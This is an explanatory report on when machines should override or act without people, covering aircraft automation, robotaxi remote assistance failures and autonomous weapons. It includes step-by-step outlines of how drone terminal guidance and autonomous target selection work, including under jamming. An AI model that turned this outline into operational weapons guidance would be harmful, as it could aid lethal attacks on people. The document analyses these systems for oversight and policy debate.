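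A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They cut the power to the motor that moved the tail and flew on to Jakarta. There was therefore a way to cancel MCAS, but the crew of Flight 610 did not find it in time.

Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and pointed pilots to the checklist for cutting power to the trim motor. On 10 March 2019 the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the power after a sensor failed. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

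Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a wrong activation within four seconds. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

The repaired software, which American regulators approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

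### When a machine should have the last word

Letting a machine overrule a person reduces harm on average when

chance the intervention is right × harm it prevents > chance it is wrong × harm it causes

An intervention is right if the person would otherwise have caused the harm it is meant to prevent. If a needless pull-up does one-hundredth of the harm of a crash, Auto GCAS is worthwhile as long as more than about 1 per cent of its interventions are right. If a wrong intervention does 100 times as much harm as a right one prevents, more than 99 per cent have to be right. MCAS was closer to the second case, because it corrected the aircraft's handling in rare situations but could cause a crash if it activated wrongly.

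| | Auto GCAS | Emergency braking | Autoland | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Avoid the ground | Avoid or soften a collision | Land the aircraft | Stop the nose rising too far |
| Signal | Flight path meets terrain | Car closing on an obstacle | Button, inactive pilot or pressure loss | One angle reading |
| Duration | Seconds | Seconds | Rest of the flight | Up to ten seconds, repeatedly |
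| How to cancel | Switch or firm push | Driver's deliberate action | Pilots can deactivate it | Power switches, in a checklist that did not mention MCAS |

A narrow task makes it easier to test how often a machine is right to overrule its operator, but it isn't enough, because MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also had a narrow task. The signal that triggers the machine must also show that the person is making a mistake or cannot act. An imminent crash into the ground is such a signal, because almost no pilot intends one. A high angle-of-attack reading, which triggered MCAS, may only mean that the sensor is broken.

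If the machine waits before it intervenes, the person has time to correct the mistake herself, and a brief intervention limits the damage if the machine is wrong. Autoland cannot be brief because an unconscious pilot may not wake up, so it relies more on a clear trigger and a way to cancel. Having several sensors helps only if the software handles conflicting readings safely, which in most cases means leaving the person in control.

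Operators have to be physically able to cancel a machine's action quickly, and they have to know how before they need to. The Ethiopian pilots knew about the switches, but by the time they used them, they could no longer correct the aircraft by hand.

### Stopping a strike or starting one

These conditions favour giving a machine authority to stop a planned strike much more than authority to start one. If software wrongly blocks an attack on a warehouse, officers can usually check the target and attack later, but nobody can undo the deaths from an attack it wrongly starts.

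Suppose operators approve 1,000 strikes, 20 of which are wrong, and software blocks 12 of the wrong strikes along with 49 lawful ones. About four in five blocks are mistaken, but the software still reduces harm if a wrong strike is more than about four times as harmful as delaying a lawful one. If software with the same accuracy started strikes, 49 of every 61 attacks would be wrong, which would be indefensible.

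The signal for stopping a strike can also be simpler than the signal for starting one. A program can check whether the latest picture of a building is more than a year old or whether its coordinates match a school on a protected list. Starting a strike requires a judgement that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and no sensor measures either. Before the strike on the school in Minab, staff reportedly ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If the software had blocked the strike, someone would have had to cancel the block deliberately, and the army could have recorded who did so and why. But if the software had taken its information only from the outdated database, it would not have found the school.

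Air defence is the main exception, for the same reasons that it cannot simply copy the automatic halts used in share trading. The case for letting a machine stop its operators is therefore strongest when delay does little harm. Even then, commanders may start to treat the machine's failure to block an attack as proof that the target is lawful, much as a pilot might use the arrows in an F-16 to fly lower.

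## Remote help when the machine asks for it

In remote assistance, a machine that reaches the limit of what it can handle requests help from a person elsewhere. This reverses the roles in the F-16's automatic dive recovery, where the aircraft takes over because the pilot has reached her limit. Driverless taxis depend on remote assistance because nobody in the car can take over.

### Advising a vehicle and driving it

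Remote assistance leaves the machine in control, unlike remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks in the United States, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its specialists can only advise a truck, and that the truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should still be able to pull off the road by itself.

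"Advice" can include identifying an object, checking whether a passenger has left a mess or drawing a path round a fallen tree. At May Mobility, which also answered Markey, agents can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. An agent who does this is in the loop for that manoeuvre, even though she never touches the controls.

Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and her command takes another 250 to return, a car going 30 mph travels 6.7 metres during the delay, not counting her reaction time. The same delay makes almost no difference to an assistant helping a car stopped at a junction. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote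 driving dangerous. It found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

Remote drivers and remote assistants also differ in how responsible they are for mistakes. A remote driver who hits a cyclist was steering, so the law can treat her much like a driver in the seat. If a remote assistant gives a bad answer, much of the responsibility lies with the company that wrote the question, trained her and let the car act on her reply. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the British government to ban remote driving from abroad, partly because police would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

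The biggest practical difference is staffing. A remote driver must give one vehicle full attention, while an assistant can help dozens in turn.

Some tools fall between the two. Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

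### One request about a school bus

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. Drivers there have to wait while a school bus's signals are active. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", according to the NTSB. The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

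Waymo had recalled its cars a month before the 12 January incident, after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases that school year in which one had illegally driven past a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In the January incident, the car stopped and requested remote help, and the person who responded made the mistake.

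Waymo told Markey that its cars can refuse unsafe advice. In one of its examples, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist, whom the car can detect for itself, is about to cross it. The car that asked about the bus did so because its software had not determined the answer, so it had little basis for rejecting the one it was given. The ability to refuse therefore protects much better against a path that would cause a collision than against a wrong answer about something the car is unsure of.

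Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the wrong answer, since the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The wording of the question put to the agent, the quality of the picture or carelessness could each explain it.

### What the companies disclose

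Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. All the specialists who deal with crashes and the police are in the United States. Agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, not an American one.

The table compares Waymo with four other companies, using their letters and later answers to Markey's office.

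| Company | Location of remote staff | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | United States and Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
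| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No | Not disclosed |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argues that the number of requests would mislead people, because its software usually resolves the question before an agent replies. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo could also publish how many of the agents' answers its cars used.

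Staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often agents help Waymo's cars. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If 70 agents each gave one answer a minute without pausing, they could give one for every 5.7 miles driven, or one for every 1.9 miles at 20 seconds an answer. The true rate may be far lower, because agents also spend time waiting.

Baidu, which runs the Chinese service Apollo Go, was not among the companies Markey questioned, but it has publicised a system for driving its cars remotely over 5G. China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow robotaxis to have remote safety staff instead of someone on board, but require at least one person for every three cars. Waymo has one person on duty for about every 43 cars. The difference may partly reflect the job, since someone expected to take over a moving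 car cannot watch 43 at once.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants is:

cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, they create 1,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 17 people busy. Keeping waits short takes more people, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length around an average of one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2.7 minutes with 17 people and six seconds with 20.

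This calculation assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut, flood or software fault can make many cars request help at once. If all 1,000 do, 20 people need 50 minutes to answer them, and the average wait is about 25 minutes. Answering every request within two minutes would take 500 people, nearly all of whom would be idle on a normal day.

A company can reduce the demand on its remote staff by running fewer cars or by having the cars request help less often. Zoox says in its letter that it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are stretched. Herrmann favours reducing requests in general. He defines an intervention as temporary, with control returning to the machine afterwards, and argues that a system that needs routine interventions should be reconfigured or replaced.

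### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog.

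Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They handled the conditions for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above normal and responses slowed, leaving some cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them, and that more than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

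A moderate shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 400 cars each drive for six minutes between dark signals and request a one-minute check at each one. Without queues, they would send about 57 requests a minute. With only 35 agents, each car would wait an extra 4.4 minutes at every signal and spend almost half its time stationary. If the cars requested a check at only every second signal, they would send about 31 requests a minute, which 35 agents could handle.

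Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests to remote agents. A sudden rise in requests about traffic lights that are out also triggers an internal alert. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could raise different questions, which the cars would still have to send to agents.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as it began. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that he also wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo told a city hearing that it had delayed suspending service so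 that passengers could finish their trips.

The hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The mayor eventually reached Waymo's executives himself.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith initially considered three explanations: the cars had lost contact, they were rejecting the agents' advice, or the company was managing its queue badly. Waymo's account supports the third. Many cars were apparently still connected during the blackout and waiting for an answer. Some junctions might even have cleared sooner if the cars had lost contact with remote assistance, because Waymo designs them to find a place to pull over when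 that happens.

Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should be called Level 4. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe state by itself. He argues that if the car needs a person's help to get out of traffic, Level 3 may be the better label.

### Stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button and then got out. Others were stuck in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, afraid to open the door. Police reported no injuries.

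This was probably a different failure from the one in San Francisco, because the reports don't suggest that the cars were waiting for advice. But again, a fault in many cars at once overwhelmed a service that had promised individual help. Physical recovery is even harder to expand than remote assistance, since each worker has to travel to the car.

Ordinary events can also affect many cars at once. Clark (2026) reported in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that holiday gridlock on 4 July left Waymo cars stranded with passengers inside. Waymo says its software needs help less often per mile as it improves. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to more cities. The average rate of requests can therefore fall while the largest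 surge grows.

### Cruise's crash and suspension

A car can also do harm because it doesn't request help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and, without any order from a remote worker, tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

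California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. A review that Cruise commissioned found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

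The crash also drew attention to how much help Cruise's cars needed. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that its cars often asked before they were sure they needed help, that they were in remote sessions for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time, and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The two staffing figures are compatible because the 1.5 workers per car included many who did other jobs. At 2 to 4 per cent, 1,000 cars would keep 20 to 40 assistants busy. Cruise's ratio would provide 50 to 67, which is more than enough on a normal day but far too few if every car asked for help at once.

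A car that cannot get help usually pulls over, but it should stay where it is if a person is trapped underneath. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, it braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo told Markey, however, that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent confirms the move. That is safe only if the software can reliably detect someone who is trapped.

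### Duties in California and Britain

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, the most significant update since 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Previously, the DMV could only suspend a company or leave it alone. It can now restrict the size of a company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which the fleet operates, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

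California's emergency response rules for autonomous vehicles took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, officials can also send an electronic order closing an area, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Under a related state law, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

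The two-minute limit applies only to how quickly the company must send the instruction, not to how quickly the cars must leave. A car that is waiting for an answer or blocked by another robotaxi may be unable to leave. The rule will help most when officials close an area before the cars get stuck.

Robotaxi companies in California also answer to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose requirements the new rules do not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An earlier CPUC document shows that the commission once did not require detailed reports of cars that had stopped when they should have been moving. A 2024 decision defined such a stop as one lasting at least two minutes, during which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo first claimed that its figures for the San Francisco blackout were confidential,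 then released them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle. The company that puts the vehicle on the market is responsible for how it drives. If a journey doesn't require anyone in the car who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee it and take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The same company may fill both roles. The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false or incomplete safety information. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

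A company could answer every request within seconds and still breach the British duty to detect problems if it failed to notice a car that had stopped without sending one. In principle, the duty makes the operator responsible for failures like the one in Wuhan. But the Act does not set a number of staff, so its effect on a surge of requests will depend on the detailed licence conditions.

### Ships and delivery drones

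Remote operators of ships usually have more time to respond. Two ships five nautical miles apart, heading straight at each other at 10 knots each, meet after 15 minutes. The electric container ship Yara Birkeland has operated commercially in Norway since 2022. During that time, a shore centre has monitored it and its owners have tested sailing without a crew.

The International Maritime Organization scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and plans a mandatory one from 2032. Its working groups agreed that every such ship needs a human master who can intervene, though the master need not be on board. This makes someone responsible for the ship but does not guarantee that the master will be attending to it when it needs help. A storm could put several ships in difficulty at the same time, and a ship in a narrow channel cannot stop and wait.

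In the United States, a person may not fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2024 the FAA gave the inspection company Percepto a waiver that allowed one operator to supervise up to 30 drones.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The drones would fly themselves, while a "flight coordinator" monitored them and gave simple commands, such as to land. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones in use. A limit on fleet size is easier to enforce than a limit on workload, but it leaves open how many drones one coordinator can help when the weather worsens.

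### One soldier and many drones

Armies want the same saving in staff. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two American computer scientists, proposed in 2003 to measure how many robots one person can operate, which they called "fan-out". In its simplest form:

fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended + time per interaction) ÷ time per interaction

If a drone works alone for 4.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle ten of them, a fan-out of ten. If poor video doubles each interaction to a minute, the fan-out falls to 5.5. Both figures assume that no two drones need attention at the same time.

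In a test for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2021, one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. The operator assigned tasks, such as watching a building, and left the flying to the software. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues measured operators' workload in the same programme. The workload often rose above their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the operators completed their missions. The test shows that one person can direct a large group of drones, but it does not show that one person could properly judge 130 attacks.

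The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. One unit said this took three people instead of nine.

Attacks are likely to bunch, because several drones may find the same convoy. If ten drones ask for approval at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the operator reaches the last after four and a half minutes. By then a truck moving at 50 km/h has travelled nearly 4 kilometres. She can let targets escape, make each decision faster or approve the whole group at once. Approving the group brings back the problem of approving a list.

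A robotaxi that loses contact can usually wait, and its company can send someone to it. Drones are harder to recover because a jammer may cut off every one in an area at once, so the operator can no longer approve, veto or redirect their attacks. A drone that hovers until the link returns is an easy target, one that flies home may reveal where its crew is, and one that carries on with its attack cannot be called off.

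## Limits set before launch, with no intervention afterwards

Some weapons have no radio link for a jammer to cut, and nobody can approve, veto or redirect what they do after launch. People control them only through limits they set beforehand.

A person can limit the type of target, the area, the duration of the search and the conditions for launch. The weapon might then attack anything in the area that matches the target type during the search. The person sets these limits, but the software picks the specific target. That choice matters little if every possible target is lawful and has no civilians nearby. But if the software can mistake a tractor for a tank, the possible targets may include things the person never meant to attack.

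### Driverless metros and insulin pumps

Limits set in advance work well in some civilian systems. Paris has run metro Line 14 without drivers since it opened in 1998. Control room staff can stop the trains, but they could do little for someone who fell onto the track just ahead of one. A train at 80 km/h that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 250 metres and 22 seconds to stop. The line therefore relies on platform-edge doors, which open only when a train is standing there, to keep people off the track. Signalling software keeps each train far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time.

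In automated insulin pump systems for people with type 1 diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures blood sugar every few minutes and software adjusts the dose, even while the wearer is asleep. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can kill, so the wearer or her doctor sets a maximum dose beforehand. In a 2019 trial with 168 patients, Sue Brown and colleagues found that users of one such system kept their blood sugar in the target range 71 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for patients with a sensor and a pump but without this automation.

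A maximum rate limits how fast harm builds up, but not the total. Suppose a sleeping patient needs 1 unit of insulin an hour and her pump can give at most 2. If the sensor wrongly reads high and the pump runs at its maximum, she gets one extra unit an hour, or six over six hours. Some pumps therefore sound an alarm and leave automatic mode if they have given the maximum for too long.

Both systems work in a small, closed setting. Almost nothing can enter a metro tunnel, and the pump measures what it is meant to control. People can also still intervene, since the control room can stop a train and a patient who wakes up can stop her pump. Operators cannot stop a weapon that has no radio link once they launch it, and it is used in places where people and vehicles come and go.

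### Which limits a machine can enforce

A robotaxi company might set an operational design domain of mapped streets, moderate speeds and clear weather. The car can check most of these conditions itself and pull over if fog sets in. A weapon can also check some of its limits, but it often can't check the most important one, whether civilians are near the target.

| Limit | How the weapon can enforce it | How it can fail |
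|---|---|---|
| Area | Compares its position with a boundary | Jamming or poor navigation gives a wrong position |
| Duration | Ends the search when a timer runs out | The weapon still has to come down somewhere |
| Target type | Compares sensor readings with a description or with trained patterns | A civilian object looks similar, or the enemy uses a decoy |
| Conditions | Can check some, such as visibility | Civilians arrive after launch |

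Unlike a timer, target recognition is unreliable. CSIS reports that developers have to keep retraining the software on new pictures because armies disguise their vehicles and build decoys. A target description that works at first may therefore be out of date within months.

### Terminal guidance: a person designates the target

Two drones can have the same frame, camera and computer and still leave people with very different amounts of control. With terminal guidance, a person designates the target and software finishes the attack. CSIS describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system:

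1. The pilot enters a code that unlocks the targeting function and flies the drone towards the target area, watching a video feed.
2. If jamming disrupts the connection, she can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jammer.
3. She finds a target on her screen and locks the software onto it.
4. The software steers the drone into the target, which may be moving at up to 80 km/h.
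5. If the connection still works, she can make small corrections. If not, the drone carries on.

The software helps even when nobody is jamming the signal, because the video can lag. Pilots told CSIS that the delay can be two to three seconds, and a truck at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 metres in that time.

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. For every 100 hits, about 567 drones miss at a hit rate of 15 per cent, compared with about 33 at 75 per cent. Fewer misses can mean fewer explosions in the wrong place, which is a humanitarian argument for terminal guidance.

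The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies, not from a controlled trial. Several organisations agreed on them, but some of the companies sell these systems. A "hit" means landing within a "reasonable radius", so the drone may reach a tank without hitting a spot where it would do much damage. The Fourth Law, which makes one guidance module, claims a smaller improvement of two to five times, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

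The Ukrainian defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reports. Without a starting number, the increase doesn't show how many strikes succeeded. It also doesn't show that the guidance became more accurate, because forces may have used it on many more drones. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls.

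If jamming cuts the link during terminal guidance, the drone flies without human control for only a short time. At 100 km/h, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Someone could walk up to the target in that time, but the pilot chose the target and saw it seconds earlier.

### Autonomous targeting: a person chooses an area

With autonomous targeting, a person chooses an area and software chooses the target. An attack typically goes like this:

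1. Developers train software to recognise a type of target, such as a tank, from thousands of pictures.
2. An operator loads a route and a search area. If she expects jamming to block satellite navigation, she also loads pictures of the terrain.
3. The drone finds its way by comparing the view from its camera with those pictures.
4. In the search area, the software calculates how closely each object it detects matches the target type.
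5. When a match is close enough, the drone attacks.

The person makes her last decision before launch, and nobody looks at the object that the software picks.

In 2025, CSIS found Ukrainian companies working towards systems that need no intervention after launch. A kit called ZIR could use autopilot software to carry out missions to "locate and neutralize targets within a specified zone" without any communication. Its recognition software could identify tanks, artillery, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. A system could identify a civilian car in order to avoid it or to target it, so a list of what a system recognises does not show what it will attack.

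The Fourth Law had a five-stage plan. Terminal guidance was the first stage and automatic targeting was the third. Eventually, pilots would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

A weapon that flies without radio contact does not necessarily choose its own target. A cruise missile can fly to fixed coordinates without any contact, but a person has chosen the building it hits. Routes for Ukraine's long-range drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and one operator told CSIS that he receives a 15 to 20 page plan describing the target and the mission minute by minute. Careful preparation can make up for a lack of later control when the target is fixed, like an oil refinery, but it helps much less when the target can move, like a truck.

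### Ukraine's rule that a person decides

According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine does not officially field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance its forces use every day.

In September the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use AI guidance. That description also fits a commander who sends a drone to search an area, even though software then picks the target. The ministry has been clearer about its program that finds enemy equipment in drone video, saying that a person decides on both the target and the strike.

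The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI that selects targets on its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). No deaths from attacks using it had come to light by late August. The rule therefore seems to describe what Ukraine allows in regular service, not everything its forces do.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

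On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Russian forces had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. As one of them approached, its software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, struck the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

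This account comes from an investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August. Hindustan Times, Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarise it. Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage of this Molniya drone and of others, some of which had failed to explode and were largely intact.

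Two of them contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras that costs from $249. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the specialists could open the stored files. They found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. The trained part of such software consists of numbers that people cannot read directly, but the code around it often lists the types of target.

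Each piece of evidence supports a different part of the claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas and no radio signals | Nobody could steer or stop the drones | They might have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drones could analyse pictures in flight | Terminal guidance uses similar hardware |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones could navigate without satellites | Navigation does not require choosing a target |
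| Code with trained types of target | The software could choose between objects | Which object it chose on 6 July |

The code is the most important evidence, because everything else is also consistent with a drone flying to a point that a person had picked. Nvidia confirmed from reporters' photographs that the computers in two drones were its product. The company said it does not sell them in Russia but cannot track resold ones. However, the interpretation of the code comes from specialists working with one side in the war. Meduza also points out that The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

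There is therefore good evidence that Russia sent drones to Zaporizhzhia that could choose their own targets. The fatal drone was probably doing so when it crashed, but this is less certain. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) makes a similarly narrow claim, that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

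The role of autonomy in the deaths is harder to judge. People chose to attack a petrol station in a city that had about 700,000 inhabitants before the war, although Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". The software seems to have picked only a spot within the station. The drone killed people because it flew into a building, not because it mistook them for propane tanks. A pilot with a video link might have steered round the building or called off the attack when she saw people there, but she might also have crashed or attacked anyway.

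The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. At Zaporizhzhia, the operators did not choose the specific target, but they knew the place to within a petrol station and could estimate the time from the length of the flight. Operators who sent a drone to search a whole district for vehicles would know far less.

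### Four other cases

The **Harpy**, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s, searches an area for radar signals and dives onto the source of a signal that matches its list. Its manufacturer has openly sold it for this purpose to several countries, so there is little doubt that it works this way. There is much less public evidence of how often it has been used in combat. Its target type is unusually narrow, since few civilian objects emit the signals of an air defence radar. But the Harpy cannot tell whether a radar is in an empty field or beside a hospital.

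Russia's **V2U** uses a camera to look for a wider range of targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts found that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to recognise targets. In combat they flew through jamming, appeared to select targets independently and used painted markings to follow one another. Bondar also writes that Russia kept refining the V2U despite civilian casualties. This is hard to reconcile with her later description of Zaporizhzhia as the first documented case of civilian deaths, unless the earlier casualties survived or nobody could document the cause.

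The V2U may have been in use since February 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. By mid-May Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, said Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's forces, in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). He also showed the BBC a captured AI drone for *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* and said that it neither sent nor received signals. Much of the coverage relies on him and on Ukrainian military intelligence, so the articles should not be counted as separate confirmations. Still, the captured drones are physical evidence that other experts could check.

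The **Kargu-2** is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported on fighting near Tripoli in Libya a year earlier, in which drones had pursued retreating fighters. It named the Kargu-2 among the weapons involved and said these weapons could attack without a data link to the operator. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for new rules, takes this to mean that people had programmed the drones to attack autonomously. But the panel described only what the weapon could do, and did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody while doing so. The manufacturer has said an operator must confirm each attack.

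The evidence is weakest for a reported attack in **Chasiv Yar**, a town in eastern Ukraine. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that about two years earlier, ten drones had cut their radio links there, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, he said the losses were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There is no footage of the strikes. People flew other drones over the area afterwards and inferred from the damage what had happened. Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that benefits from such stories, and Ukraine has not confirmed his account.

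If true, the claim describes an attack limited to an area but hardly limited by type of target. Kokhanovskyy said of the search area, "Everything it sees will be killed." Such an attack would be lawful only if everyone in the area were a combatant who had not surrendered and was not too badly wounded to fight.

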